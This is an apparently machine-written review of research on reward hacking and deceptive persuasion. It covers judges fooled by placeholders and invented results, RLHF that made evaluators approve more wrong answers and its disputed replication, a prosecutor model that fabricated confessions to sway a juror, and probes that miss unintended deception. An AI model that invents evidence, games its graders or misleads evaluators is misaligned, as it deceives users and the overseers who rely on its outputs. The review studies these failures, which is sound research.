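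Their judge read titles and abstracts, which often report results. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that such a judge may respond to how results are phrased, or to fashionable topics. They removed the results from their training data and had their reward model judge each idea together with its research goal. The reward model placed 48% of papers in the correct one of five citation levels. Three language models then compared the idea generator's ideas with those in real papers, and by majority vote judged 31% impactful before any training and 52% after reinforcement learning. The strictest of the three judged 20% of the trained model's ideas impactful and the most lenient 82%, though both figures were far higher than before training.

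Kale and colleagues print one of the trained model's ideas, a system for detecting fake faces. The model wrote that the method achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with far fewer labeled examples than usual. Nobody had built the system, so there were no results to report, and if the claim raised the score, it was a persuasion exploit. When they explain why the idea counted as impactful, they cite its concrete technical detail, not this claim. A single example can't show what reinforcement learning taught the model, but no training step would have penalized an invented result.

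Clear exploits did appear in *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded a model when a judge decided that the model's idea matched the one in an accepted paper. The model learned to write at great length, or so vaguely that its idea would match almost anything. It also learned to leave a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge, which was given the real abstract, filled in the placeholder while reasoning, compared the idea it had supplied with the abstract, and declared a match.

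Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompts for the judge and settled on a small panel of models that discuss each idea. On 177 expert-labeled examples, 15% of the ideas their first judge rewarded didn't deserve it, compared with none for the final panel. Those examples came from earlier training runs, so they can show that the panel rejects known tricks, but not that a model trained against it would fail to find new ones. The researchers evaluated the finished generator with language models and expert opinion, neither of which involves running an experiment.

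### Checking against later papers and real results

An easy way to check research ideas is to see whether other researchers later publish similar ones. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a language model write 200 ideas using only literature from before June 2023, then looked for similar papers published over the next 30 months. Ideas scored higher if they resembled papers that were widely cited or appeared at top conferences. Half the ideas came from a system that could look up earlier papers, and these scored 2.5 times as high as the rest, while a language-model judge rated the two halves almost equally. Within that half, ideas the judge found more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). This is partly a result of the method, because an idea that nobody else has had can't resemble a published paper. But Jiang warns that optimizing against such judges could produce ideas that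 sound impressive and are empty.

Yang and Shi (2026) tested that warning directly in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*. They used two collections of machine-learning results so complete that a program could check any hypothesis against them. A typical hypothesis is that one change to a neural network helps more when some other feature is present. They had one model repeatedly revise the instructions and workflow for generating hypotheses, to raise a judge's ratings for novelty and quality. The ratings rose for all three models that generated hypotheses, on both collections, while the share of true hypotheses fell by 46% to 68%.

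The optimized instructions banned two types of hypothesis "because experts find them obvious", and those types were the most often true. On one collection, only 35–43% of the remaining hypotheses were true, compared with 80–96% of ordinary hypotheses of the same type. The judge still chose the optimized hypotheses in four of six comparisons when Yang and Shi removed the sentence explaining each one, so persuasive explanations were not the main reason it chose them. The judge had favored surprising claims, which are often false. This was one optimization run with model judges, but none of the other projects comes closer to measuring how optimizing hypotheses for approval affects how often they are true.

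Experiments that test open-ended ideas are rarer. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports one in which ten people rated 40 ideas before an automated system tried them. Some ideas shifted toward a more familiar topic during the experiments, so the final reports didn't always cover the ideas people had rated.

The alternative is to base the reward on experimental results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) goes partway by training a judge to predict which of two ideas will do better in experiments. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs them. An evolutionary search guided by the results raised a small model's accuracy on math problems from 48% to 69%, slightly above the best result from students in a Stanford course. Reinforcement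 learning on the same kind of reward improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out.

Measured results could also be misleading. During early development, several of the ideas changed a language model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, which improved its score without making it a better model. Si and colleagues stopped this by rewriting the final test to reveal one word at a time.

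## Did RLHF teach models to mislead their evaluators? An experiment and its failed replication

The groups that optimized research ideas used language models as judges in training and in most of the final comparisons. To find out whether optimized text also misleads people, researchers have to train a model against a proxy judge and then show its output to human evaluators. Wen and colleagues did this in an experiment presented at ICLR 2025. After RLHF, the model's outputs were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved more of them and caught fewer of the wrong ones. Three other researchers later found that the training code had cut out most of the text the model was answering questions about. When they fixed this and made some other changes, training made the model more accurate.

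### Unintended sophistry

During RLHF, the model's reward is the proxy's score, not correctness or the ratings of time-pressed evaluators. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether training on this reward would also raise human approval. The model never receives the evaluators' verdicts, so it can raise their approval only through what it learns from the proxy's score.

Wen and colleagues call this result U-Sophistry (U for "unintended"). The model gets better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong, although its developers did nothing to encourage this. Earlier work had mostly studied behavior that was either unintended or misleading, but not both. In one case, a boat in a video game learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly, which nobody had intended but which did not mislead anyone. Other researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing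 a model to deceive or by training it to write vulnerable code. Wen and colleagues call this I-Sophistry, for "intended". They said their own experiment differed because it used "standard, innocuous practices", and the later dispute is largely about that description.

### Reading passages and writing programs

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question has four possible answers, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it. Three to five readers with no time limit provided the gold labels.

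They trained the model against two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one learned from human verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study of AI debate. The general one learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two chatbots and choose the better response.

The second task came from APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. The model wrote a Python program to solve each problem. Problems had 34 unit tests on average, each of which ran the program on one input and checked the output. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

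Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they designed a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward therefore required a program to pass only the two easiest unit tests, the two that the most programs from the initial model could pass. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

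Wen and colleagues used two models that are small by current standards, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained each one to imitate good examples, producing the "initial" models, and then ran reinforcement learning against the training reward.

### The evaluators

For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 after a training phase. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. For APPS, they hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. Some of the 10 they dropped had submitted verdicts that seemed to come from ChatGPT.

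QuALITY evaluators had three minutes per question and could read the passage. APPS evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases of their own. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, up to $9 for a correct and fully confident verdict on a program. They did not know whether an output came from the initial or the trained model, and they never judged the same question twice.

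Evaluators stated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each comparison. They calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, so the trained model couldn't raise this rate just by failing on different questions.

### More approval and more mistakes

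In all three comparisons, approval rose much more than correctness, which barely changed.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
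| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. This may be partly because the scoring treated "I'm not sure" as a rejection, which counted as an error whenever the answer was right.

The task-specific column also suggests that people became less willing to approve right answers. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points, but overall approval rose by only 6. If about half the answers were wrong, approval of right answers must have fallen, by very roughly 10 points. Cai and colleagues found that explanations written without feedback from the judge mostly made judges more lenient toward right and wrong answers alike, whereas optimization here seems to have made people worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

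Most evaluators' error rates rose, and the average increase was statistically significant in each comparison, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the results. The evidence is weakest for APPS, where there were only ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049. Evaluators also didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's work. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes for both models. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

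Wen and colleagues also ran the training with correctness itself as the reward, and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions again. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. On QuALITY, the arguments were generally unconvincing because nothing rewarded the model for improving them. Many evaluators chose "I'm not sure". This control is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the outputs misleading. It doesn't show whether that reward had the same flaws as an ordinary reward model.

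### How wrong answers got past people

Both the initial and the trained reading models made up evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable. One question concerned open-access journals, which are free to read. The wrong answer was that redirecting funds to them would increase publishers' funds. The initial model defended it with a muddled argument that publishers would no longer need to charge readers. The trained model produced long quotations with named researchers and precise sums, including a benefit of $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. One evaluator agreed because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

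The trained model also picked real passages more skillfully. In a science fiction story about beings called Belphins, both models wrongly argued that the Belphins were aliens and not robots. One evaluator noticed that the initial model's quotation didn't support this, but another accepted the trained model's evidence. The trained model's arguments were more consistent too. The initial model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed the error to evaluators.

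The made-up statistics are clear persuasion exploits, but consistency is harder to classify. People who argue coherently often understand the subject, but here the model learned to argue coherently without becoming more accurate.

In the programming task, wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. One of the trained model's programs passed four tests written by the evaluator, who was completely sure it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the problem's official tests.

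The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which break a program into named parts, and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which these programs were good at passing. Evaluators often looked first for places where a program might crash on an unusual input, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind.

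### A lie detector with nothing to detect?

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's internal activity instead of its text, could catch the misleading outputs. In earlier work, a probe scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is chance, at spotting flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues improved the method and tried many settings, but the probe did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model.

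They sensibly conclude that detectors tested on deliberately deceptive models may fail on misleading behavior that arises unintentionally. A probe might also fail here simply because it has nothing to find. A sleeper agent's network has to represent whether the trigger is present, but a small model that writes a wrong program may have no internal sign that the program is wrong.

### What the training code left out

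Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment, using AI feedback instead of human feedback. They first reran the training on QuALITY with the general reward model and got much the same result as the original, with the proxy's score rising while accuracy fell somewhat.

But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases. This made Chandna and colleagues suspicious, so they went through the code and found two problems.

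First, the model being trained received only the beginning of each passage. The code cut the text at about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but not nearly this much. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it judged the shortened text insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of cases.

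The second problem was that neither reward model received any of the passage when scoring, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. An invented quotation would therefore score as well as an equally well-written one from the story.

Together these problems mainly train the model to persuade. It usually can't produce the right answer, so it guesses. The reward model can't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, so the main way to score higher is to defend the guess more convincingly. Chandna and colleagues argue that developers would treat both problems as major bugs, and that the experiment therefore resembles intended sophistry (I-Sophistry) more than unintended sophistry.

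They also complain that the paper never mentions these choices, which is nearly true. An appendix table on the training data lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the inputs of the trained model, which did see part of it. A reader couldn't have worked out from the table what either model received.

The insufficiency figure needs some care because GPT-4o judged whether the shortened text settled the question unambiguously. A model can beat chance with partial clues, and accuracy rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly. If that run used the same shortened passages, the missing text can't fully explain why accuracy stayed flat under the other rewards. The more important flaw would then be a judge that couldn't recognize correct answers.

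### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the trained model and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the trained model reason before answering, whereas the original experiment had it answer first and then justify its answer.

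With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The proxy's score also rose. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the proxy's score with a fall in accuracy, so by their definition it no longer occurred.

Because they had changed several things at once, they ran another test. They kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, as in the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall while the proxy's score rose, so there was still no reward hacking by their definition.

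This test clearly shows that the missing text stopped the model from learning to answer correctly. It fits less well with Chandna and colleagues' statement that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text, since the reward hacking didn't return when the text was missing again. The newer model or the new instructions must have mattered too, but they didn't test these separately. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, because it depends on an older model or on details of the prompts.

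Their stricter definition of reward hacking also differs from what Wen and colleagues measured in people. In the human study, correctness barely changed while approval rose. A model that keeps guessing at random but defends its guesses better would not be reward hacking under the stricter definition, yet it could still mislead evaluators. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so nobody knows how people would have judged either model's outputs.

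The replication had other limits. Each run with full passages took about three days on eight high-end processors, and the replicators had the resources for only one run at a time. They did not retrain the model with the task-specific reward model, although they see no reason that reward model would be immune, since it had learned to judge arguments without the passage.

### Was the flawed judge part of the design?

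The critique first appeared on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025, with a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because they wanted to know what happens when supervision is poor. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system in which researchers create a problem in order to study it. They still consider the deception unintended, because they never told the model to deceive people, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception.

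They also defend the setup as realistic. Common reinforcement learning software truncates long texts, and although the largest AI companies can afford to train on full documents, many smaller ones can't. They left the passage out of the reward model's input because people with limited time can't check every argument against a long article. They concede that intention is a matter of degree and that people can debate where to draw the line.

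A weak reward model doesn't turn an experiment into intentional deception, since every reward model has flaws and developers rarely know all of them. But the paper described its pipeline as standard and contrasted it with work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked", so a reader would not have expected deliberately weakened supervision.

The argument from limited time is also only partly convincing. The human evaluators had three minutes, but they had the passage and could look up a suspicious quotation. The reward model could never do this, so it gave the model no incentive to avoid inventing quotations, while even a judge who catches one in five would provide some. Human judges in the earlier debate study also worked without the passage, but they had a tool that checked whether quotations were real, and in some versions they heard an opposing argument.

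### The programming result

The critique weakens the programming result less. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suspect the limit rewarded dense code, which would be harder for people to read. But they did not repeat the training, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

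The programming reward has a different weakness as evidence about RLHF, because it didn't come from a reward model trained on human verdicts. Wen and colleagues built it to be as easy to satisfy as a hurried evaluator, and in their reply they describe its flaws as synthetic. The result therefore shows that a model trained to write programs that pass two easy tests tends to write programs that also pass a few more easy tests written by people. This is useful to know because many developers train models on limited tests.

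The later paper *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) raises the question of whether such training teaches a model new ways to pass weak tests. Zhang trained small coding models on 250 simple problems, rewarding programs in one version for passing about three original tests and in the other for passing about a hundred stricter ones. Many programs passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Close inspection of the main model's results showed that 48% of these programs were wrong, while the remaining discrepancies came from faults in the tests or problem descriptions.

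The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and models produced the same wrong outputs before training. Zhang concludes that the weak tests probably selected errors the models already made, rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. The models trained on weak tests also did almost as well on new problems as those trained on strict tests.

The models here were much smaller than in the APPS experiment, the problems were easier and no people judged the programs, so this isn't a replication. But it does make the claim that RLHF taught the model to "hack" human tests look less certain. Wen and colleagues show that the trained model's wrong programs passed more of the evaluators' tests, but the initial model may also have written a few wrong programs that passed. Training may only have made these more common, though the effect on an evaluator would be the same.

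### The missing human study

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri co-wrote, argues that a claim about misleading people should rest on evidence from people, and that researchers should check whether a finding survives changes to the design. Wen and colleagues have evidence from people that training made wrong outputs harder for evaluators to catch in their setup, and nobody has seriously disputed it. They haven't shown that this would still happen with a reward model that can see what it is judging.

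Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They say it has already happened in products trained on ratings from their own users rather than from paid evaluators. Reward hacking can also occur without hidden text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems against a weaker AI judge, and its accuracy fall as reward rose. But nobody appears to have repeated the human evaluation with a repaired version of the reading task, so it is still unclear how much ordinary RLHF misleads paid evaluators.

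Such a study would need to measure both how convincing the wrong answers are and how many there are. With the general reward model, evaluators in the original experiment would have approved roughly 22 wrong answers in every 100 answers before training and 35 afterward. Suppose the repaired model's wrong answers were as convincing as those of the original trained model, so that 70% got past the evaluators. At 72% accuracy, 28 answers in 100 would be wrong and evaluators would approve about 20 of them, slightly fewer than before training, though each wrong answer would be much harder to catch.

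## Training a model to persuade a juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials, with a second model as the juror. They rewarded the prosecutor only for changing the juror's mind, whether or not it argued for the truth. With training, it became far more persuasive and invented several times as much evidence as before. This case is simpler than ordinary RLHF, where developers hope the reward will favor correct answers, so when a model becomes misleading, people can disagree about whether to blame the method or a badly built judge.

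### Trials with a fixed list of evidence

The cases come from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Cheng, Shen and colleagues had already split each transcript into separate items of evidence, such as a constable's account of a search, for *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026). Wei and colleagues used 1,121 of these cases for training and 100 for testing.

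Only the prosecutor sees the list of evidence. In each of three rounds, it writes an argument of about 500 words, and the juror replies with its reasoning and a probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor reads the reply before writing its next argument. It may leave out evidence that helps the defendant, but its instructions require it to be honest about what it presents.

The fixed list makes fabrication measurable. In an open political argument, a fact-checker who can't find support for a claim doesn't know whether the model invented it or the search missed something. In these trials, a third model, the auditor, checks the arguments against the list. It counts a claim as fabricated if the claim asserts a specific new fact, such as a named witness or a document, that isn't on the list. Far-fetched conclusions from real evidence don't count as fabrication. The auditor counts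 distortions of real items separately, as misrepresentation. For example, if the list says that a witness saw a man of similar build near a shop, saying that the witness recognized the defendant inside would be misrepresentation.

The neutral juror starts with a 50% probability of guilt. The stubborn juror starts at 10%, with instructions to demand overwhelming, corroborated evidence and to discount mere rhetoric. The reward is

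reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and r_f is a score for writing in the required format. The difference μ₃ − μ₀ is called the belief shift, and with the stubborn juror it can't exceed 0.9. The defendant's actual guilt has no effect on the reward.

The juror also could not detect invented evidence. It never saw the list, and it was told that the prosecutor might hold evidence back but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true." A juror following these instructions had to accept an invented confession as true. This resembles the disputed RLHF experiment, whose reward model scored quotations without seeing the passage. The results show what a model learns when fabrication carries no risk, and a juror with access to the list might have discouraged much of it.

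### More convictions and more invented evidence

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. On the test cases with the stubborn juror, Qwen3-4B began with an average belief shift of 0.49 and Qwen3-8B with one of 0.37, and training brought both to 0.86. This juror's belief in guilt started at 10%, so the trained prosecutors raised it to about 96% on average.

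Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, counting as misaligned those that Wei and colleagues consider illegitimate. Training mostly made the models do more of what they already did occasionally.

After training, Qwen3-4B used false information in 73% of games with the neutral juror and in nearly all games with the stubborn one. The stubborn juror's skepticism encouraged fabrication because it led the juror to ask for stronger evidence, which the prosecutor could invent without penalty.

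In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. Qwen3-4B, as prosecutor, first relied mostly on real evidence, including a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed, and the juror's estimate rose to 45%. The juror said the case still lacked an eyewitness or a confession. In the second round, Qwen3-4B cited a confession in one defendant's handwriting and surveillance video from the pub where the men had met the sailor. Qwen3-4B must have made up the video, because the court records end in 1913, before pubs had surveillance cameras.

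The invented confession is a clear persuasion exploit, and the juror's feedback had indicated what to invent. Imitative generalization and RLHF also repeat judging and revision, and a judge who explains exactly what would convince them may help a dishonest writer as much as an honest one.

### Selling houses and giving advice

To see whether the habit carried over, Wei and colleagues tested the trained models on two tasks from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house and has information on up to five of its features, such as whether it has a garage or is quiet. In the other, a nutritionist advises a tired patient and knows which of five claims are true, for example that exercise boosts energy and herbal tea doesn't.

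After the courtroom training, both models fabricated substantially more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, though they had never received a reward for either task. Qwen3-8B's count of fabrications more than doubled. The nutrition test is narrow because its 28 games all draw on the same five claims, but the 211 house games cover many combinations of features.

### Which strategies moved the juror

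Wei and colleagues next asked which strategies were associated with larger belief shifts. They used a list of 42 strategies and classed 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned strategies either distort the facts, as false information and misrepresentation do, or pressure the juror. In belief coercion, for example, the prosecutor pressures the juror by telling them what probability or verdict to reach.

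They collected 8,800 games with the stubborn juror, using both models and three kinds of prompt: the ordinary prompt, one that listed all the permitted and forbidden strategies, and one that told the prosecutor to use a single named strategy. The auditor recorded which strategies appeared in each game.

Some cases are easy to win with any strategy, and some prompts produce better arguments in general. Wei and colleagues therefore adjusted both the juror's final belief and the record of each strategy's use for the average effects of the case and of the prompt and model, then correlated what remained. A positive correlation means that games using a strategy ended with a higher belief in guilt than expected from the case, prompt and model.

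Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, and training had also increased these strategies the most. But several aligned strategies also had positive correlations, including logical appeal and anchoring (setting an early reference point for later judgments). A given belief shift received the same reward whether it came from a sound inference or an invented witness. Wei and colleagues suggest that training then favors the effective strategies that are easiest to find.

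These correlations don't show how much each strategy contributed. A prosecutor who invents a confession may also tell the juror that guilt is now 90% certain, in which case the correlation for coercion would partly reflect the effect of the confession.

Some of the 31 "aligned" strategies are also not asymmetric. Time pressure, appeals to guilt or fear, and telling people what they already believe work about as well for a false conclusion as for a true one. A prosecutor could use only aligned strategies, hide the evidence for the defense, and still win the conviction of an innocent person. Wei and colleagues measured how the prosecutor argued, not whether the juror reached the right verdict.

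### Lying or losing track of the evidence

A prosecutor might know that a claim isn't on the list and present it anyway, which Wei and colleagues call deception. Or it might mistakenly believe that the list supports the claim, which they call hallucination. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because teaching a model to recognize fabrications can help only if it doesn't already recognize them.

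For each model, the researchers took 100 fabricated claims from before training, 100 from halfway through and 100 from the end. They asked the model at each stage, in two ways, whether each claim was true. For the direct question, they showed the model the case and the evidence, outside any trial. For the in-role question, they replayed the trial up to the moment before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt and require a truthful answer.

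Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, which suggests that they had become more blatant. But as training went on, the models became worse at recognizing any given set of fabrications. They also made more errors when playing their role than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication comes from hallucination, and that the pressure of the role makes it worse.

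There are other possible explanations. All the test claims were supposed to be fabrications, so a model that had become more willing to call any statement true would also have scored worse. A prosecutor who had been deceiving the juror might also deceive the judge, so its errors in role could be further lies. This second explanation applies less to the direct question.

The auditor also made mistakes when extracting claims. For example, in the trial of Francis Smith for killing a man during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, it flagged as a fabrication the statement that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night. Under its instructions, statements about what is missing from the record should not count as false claims.

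### Rules and good examples

Wei and colleagues first tried giving the prosecutor a "guidance" prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. They also fine-tuned the models on clean demonstrations, 614 games in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategies. In one version each model learned from its own clean games, and in another it learned from those of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

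The table shows how much each method reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game before reinforcement learning began.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean games | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | 45.1% | 16.4% |

These gains faded once training with the original reward began, although models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained better than the others. In some games, the prosecutor correctly described the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument. The rules were in its prompt throughout, but breaking them still earned more reward.

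### Penalties for misaligned strategies

The next method changed the reward. The auditor checked each game for the 11 misaligned strategies, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 points for each one it used. All these runs used the guidance prompt and lasted 200 steps.

| Starting point | Model | Fall in misaligned strategies | Gain in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 27.3% |
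| No demonstrations | Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 48.5% |

Penalties worked much better than rules alone, but they made the models less persuasive. Without guidance or penalties, Qwen3-4B's belief shift grew by about 76% and Qwen3-8B's more than doubled. Starting from the models' own clean games gave much the same final results as starting without demonstrations. The best compromise combined guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's games and penalties. With it, the two small models balanced persuasiveness and misaligned strategies about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

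Penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because they give the prosecutor an incentive to keep its most effective misaligned strategy and drop the rest. Qwen3-4B's belief shift rose by 0.37 under the original reward. If a single misaligned strategy could produce that whole gain, it would still be worth using after a penalty of 0.3. Using two would bring a penalty of 0.6, which is more than the gain.

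The penalty also depends only on whether the prosecutor fabricated anything, so inventing five more facts after the first doesn't increase it. Penalizing each fabricated claim would remove this loophole, and the auditor already counts them.

### Teaching the model to recognize fabrications

If the prosecutor fabricated because it had lost track of the evidence, training it to recognize fabrications should help. Wei and colleagues added this as a second training task, using four kinds of statement with 481 examples of each. The first two were real evidence and fabrications by the original models. The fabrications were much shorter, so a model could have told the two apart by length alone. Wei and colleagues therefore added real items with one detail changed, which were false, and reworded real items, which were true.

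The models became almost perfect at this task but used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before. Any fabrications they still produced look more like deception under the definitions Wei and colleagues use, since the models could recognize such claims when asked. The penalties reduced misaligned strategies but did not improve recognition much. Both results suggest the prosecutors mainly lacked a reason to avoid fabrication.

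### When models play the juror and the auditor

The juror was a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and such models are poor substitutes for human jurors. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people publicly mark replies that have changed their minds. Eight models judged whether each reply would change the poster's mind. Their agreement with the posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. Wei and colleagues found similar trade-offs when another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror, but that is weak evidence about human jurors.

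Persuasive skill learned from simulated people can work on real ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. People shown pairs of sales pitches preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Misrepresentation in that model's pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so it probably doesn't explain the preference.

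The juror model was also the auditor, and in the penalty runs it both set the penalties and measured the improvement. A prosecutor could therefore have learned to hide misaligned strategies from it. The auditor stayed fixed, unlike detectors that developers train against persuaders. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. The games included some from models trained with penalties, which is reassuring, but none from models trained on belief shift alone, so the check doesn't directly cover the rise from one fabrication to six.

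Both main prosecutors were small models. Qwen3-14B showed the same general pattern, but it is also far smaller than frontier models. Nobody has shown how a frontier model would behave under this training, including whether it would fabricate more subtly.

### Seventy-seven thousand people

The largest study with human judges is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

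Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. They fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, and they trained a proxy judge on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. When the judge was used, the model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n selection, a much lighter form of optimization than the prosecutors' reinforcement learning.

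With two open models, the proxy judge raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Imitating persuasive conversations had almost no effect on persuasion but raised accuracy by 4.89 points. Selecting for persuasion therefore made the models somewhat less accurate, but they were still far more reliable than the prosecutors. The proxy judge had a smaller effect on the companies' own commercial models, raising their persuasive effect by 0.63 points on average.

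Other changes reduced accuracy more. When prompted to rely on facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% under those prompts to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A language model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

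Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.5 points but it became no more persuasive. Across the study, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims showed no additional benefit after controlling for the total number of claims. The models apparently became less accurate because they made more claims. The prosecutors' situation was different because they had limited true evidence and the juror kept asking for more.

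A later study suggests that people do little to discourage inaccurate claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Making many claims therefore fits the definition of a symmetric technique, at least when a model can produce as many for one side as for the other.

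The same study suggests that limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages may weaken this technique. The AI persuaders were normally more effective than elite debaters, even after the debaters had practiced against them. When the researchers restricted the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

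## User approval as the judge: sycophancy in deployed chatbots

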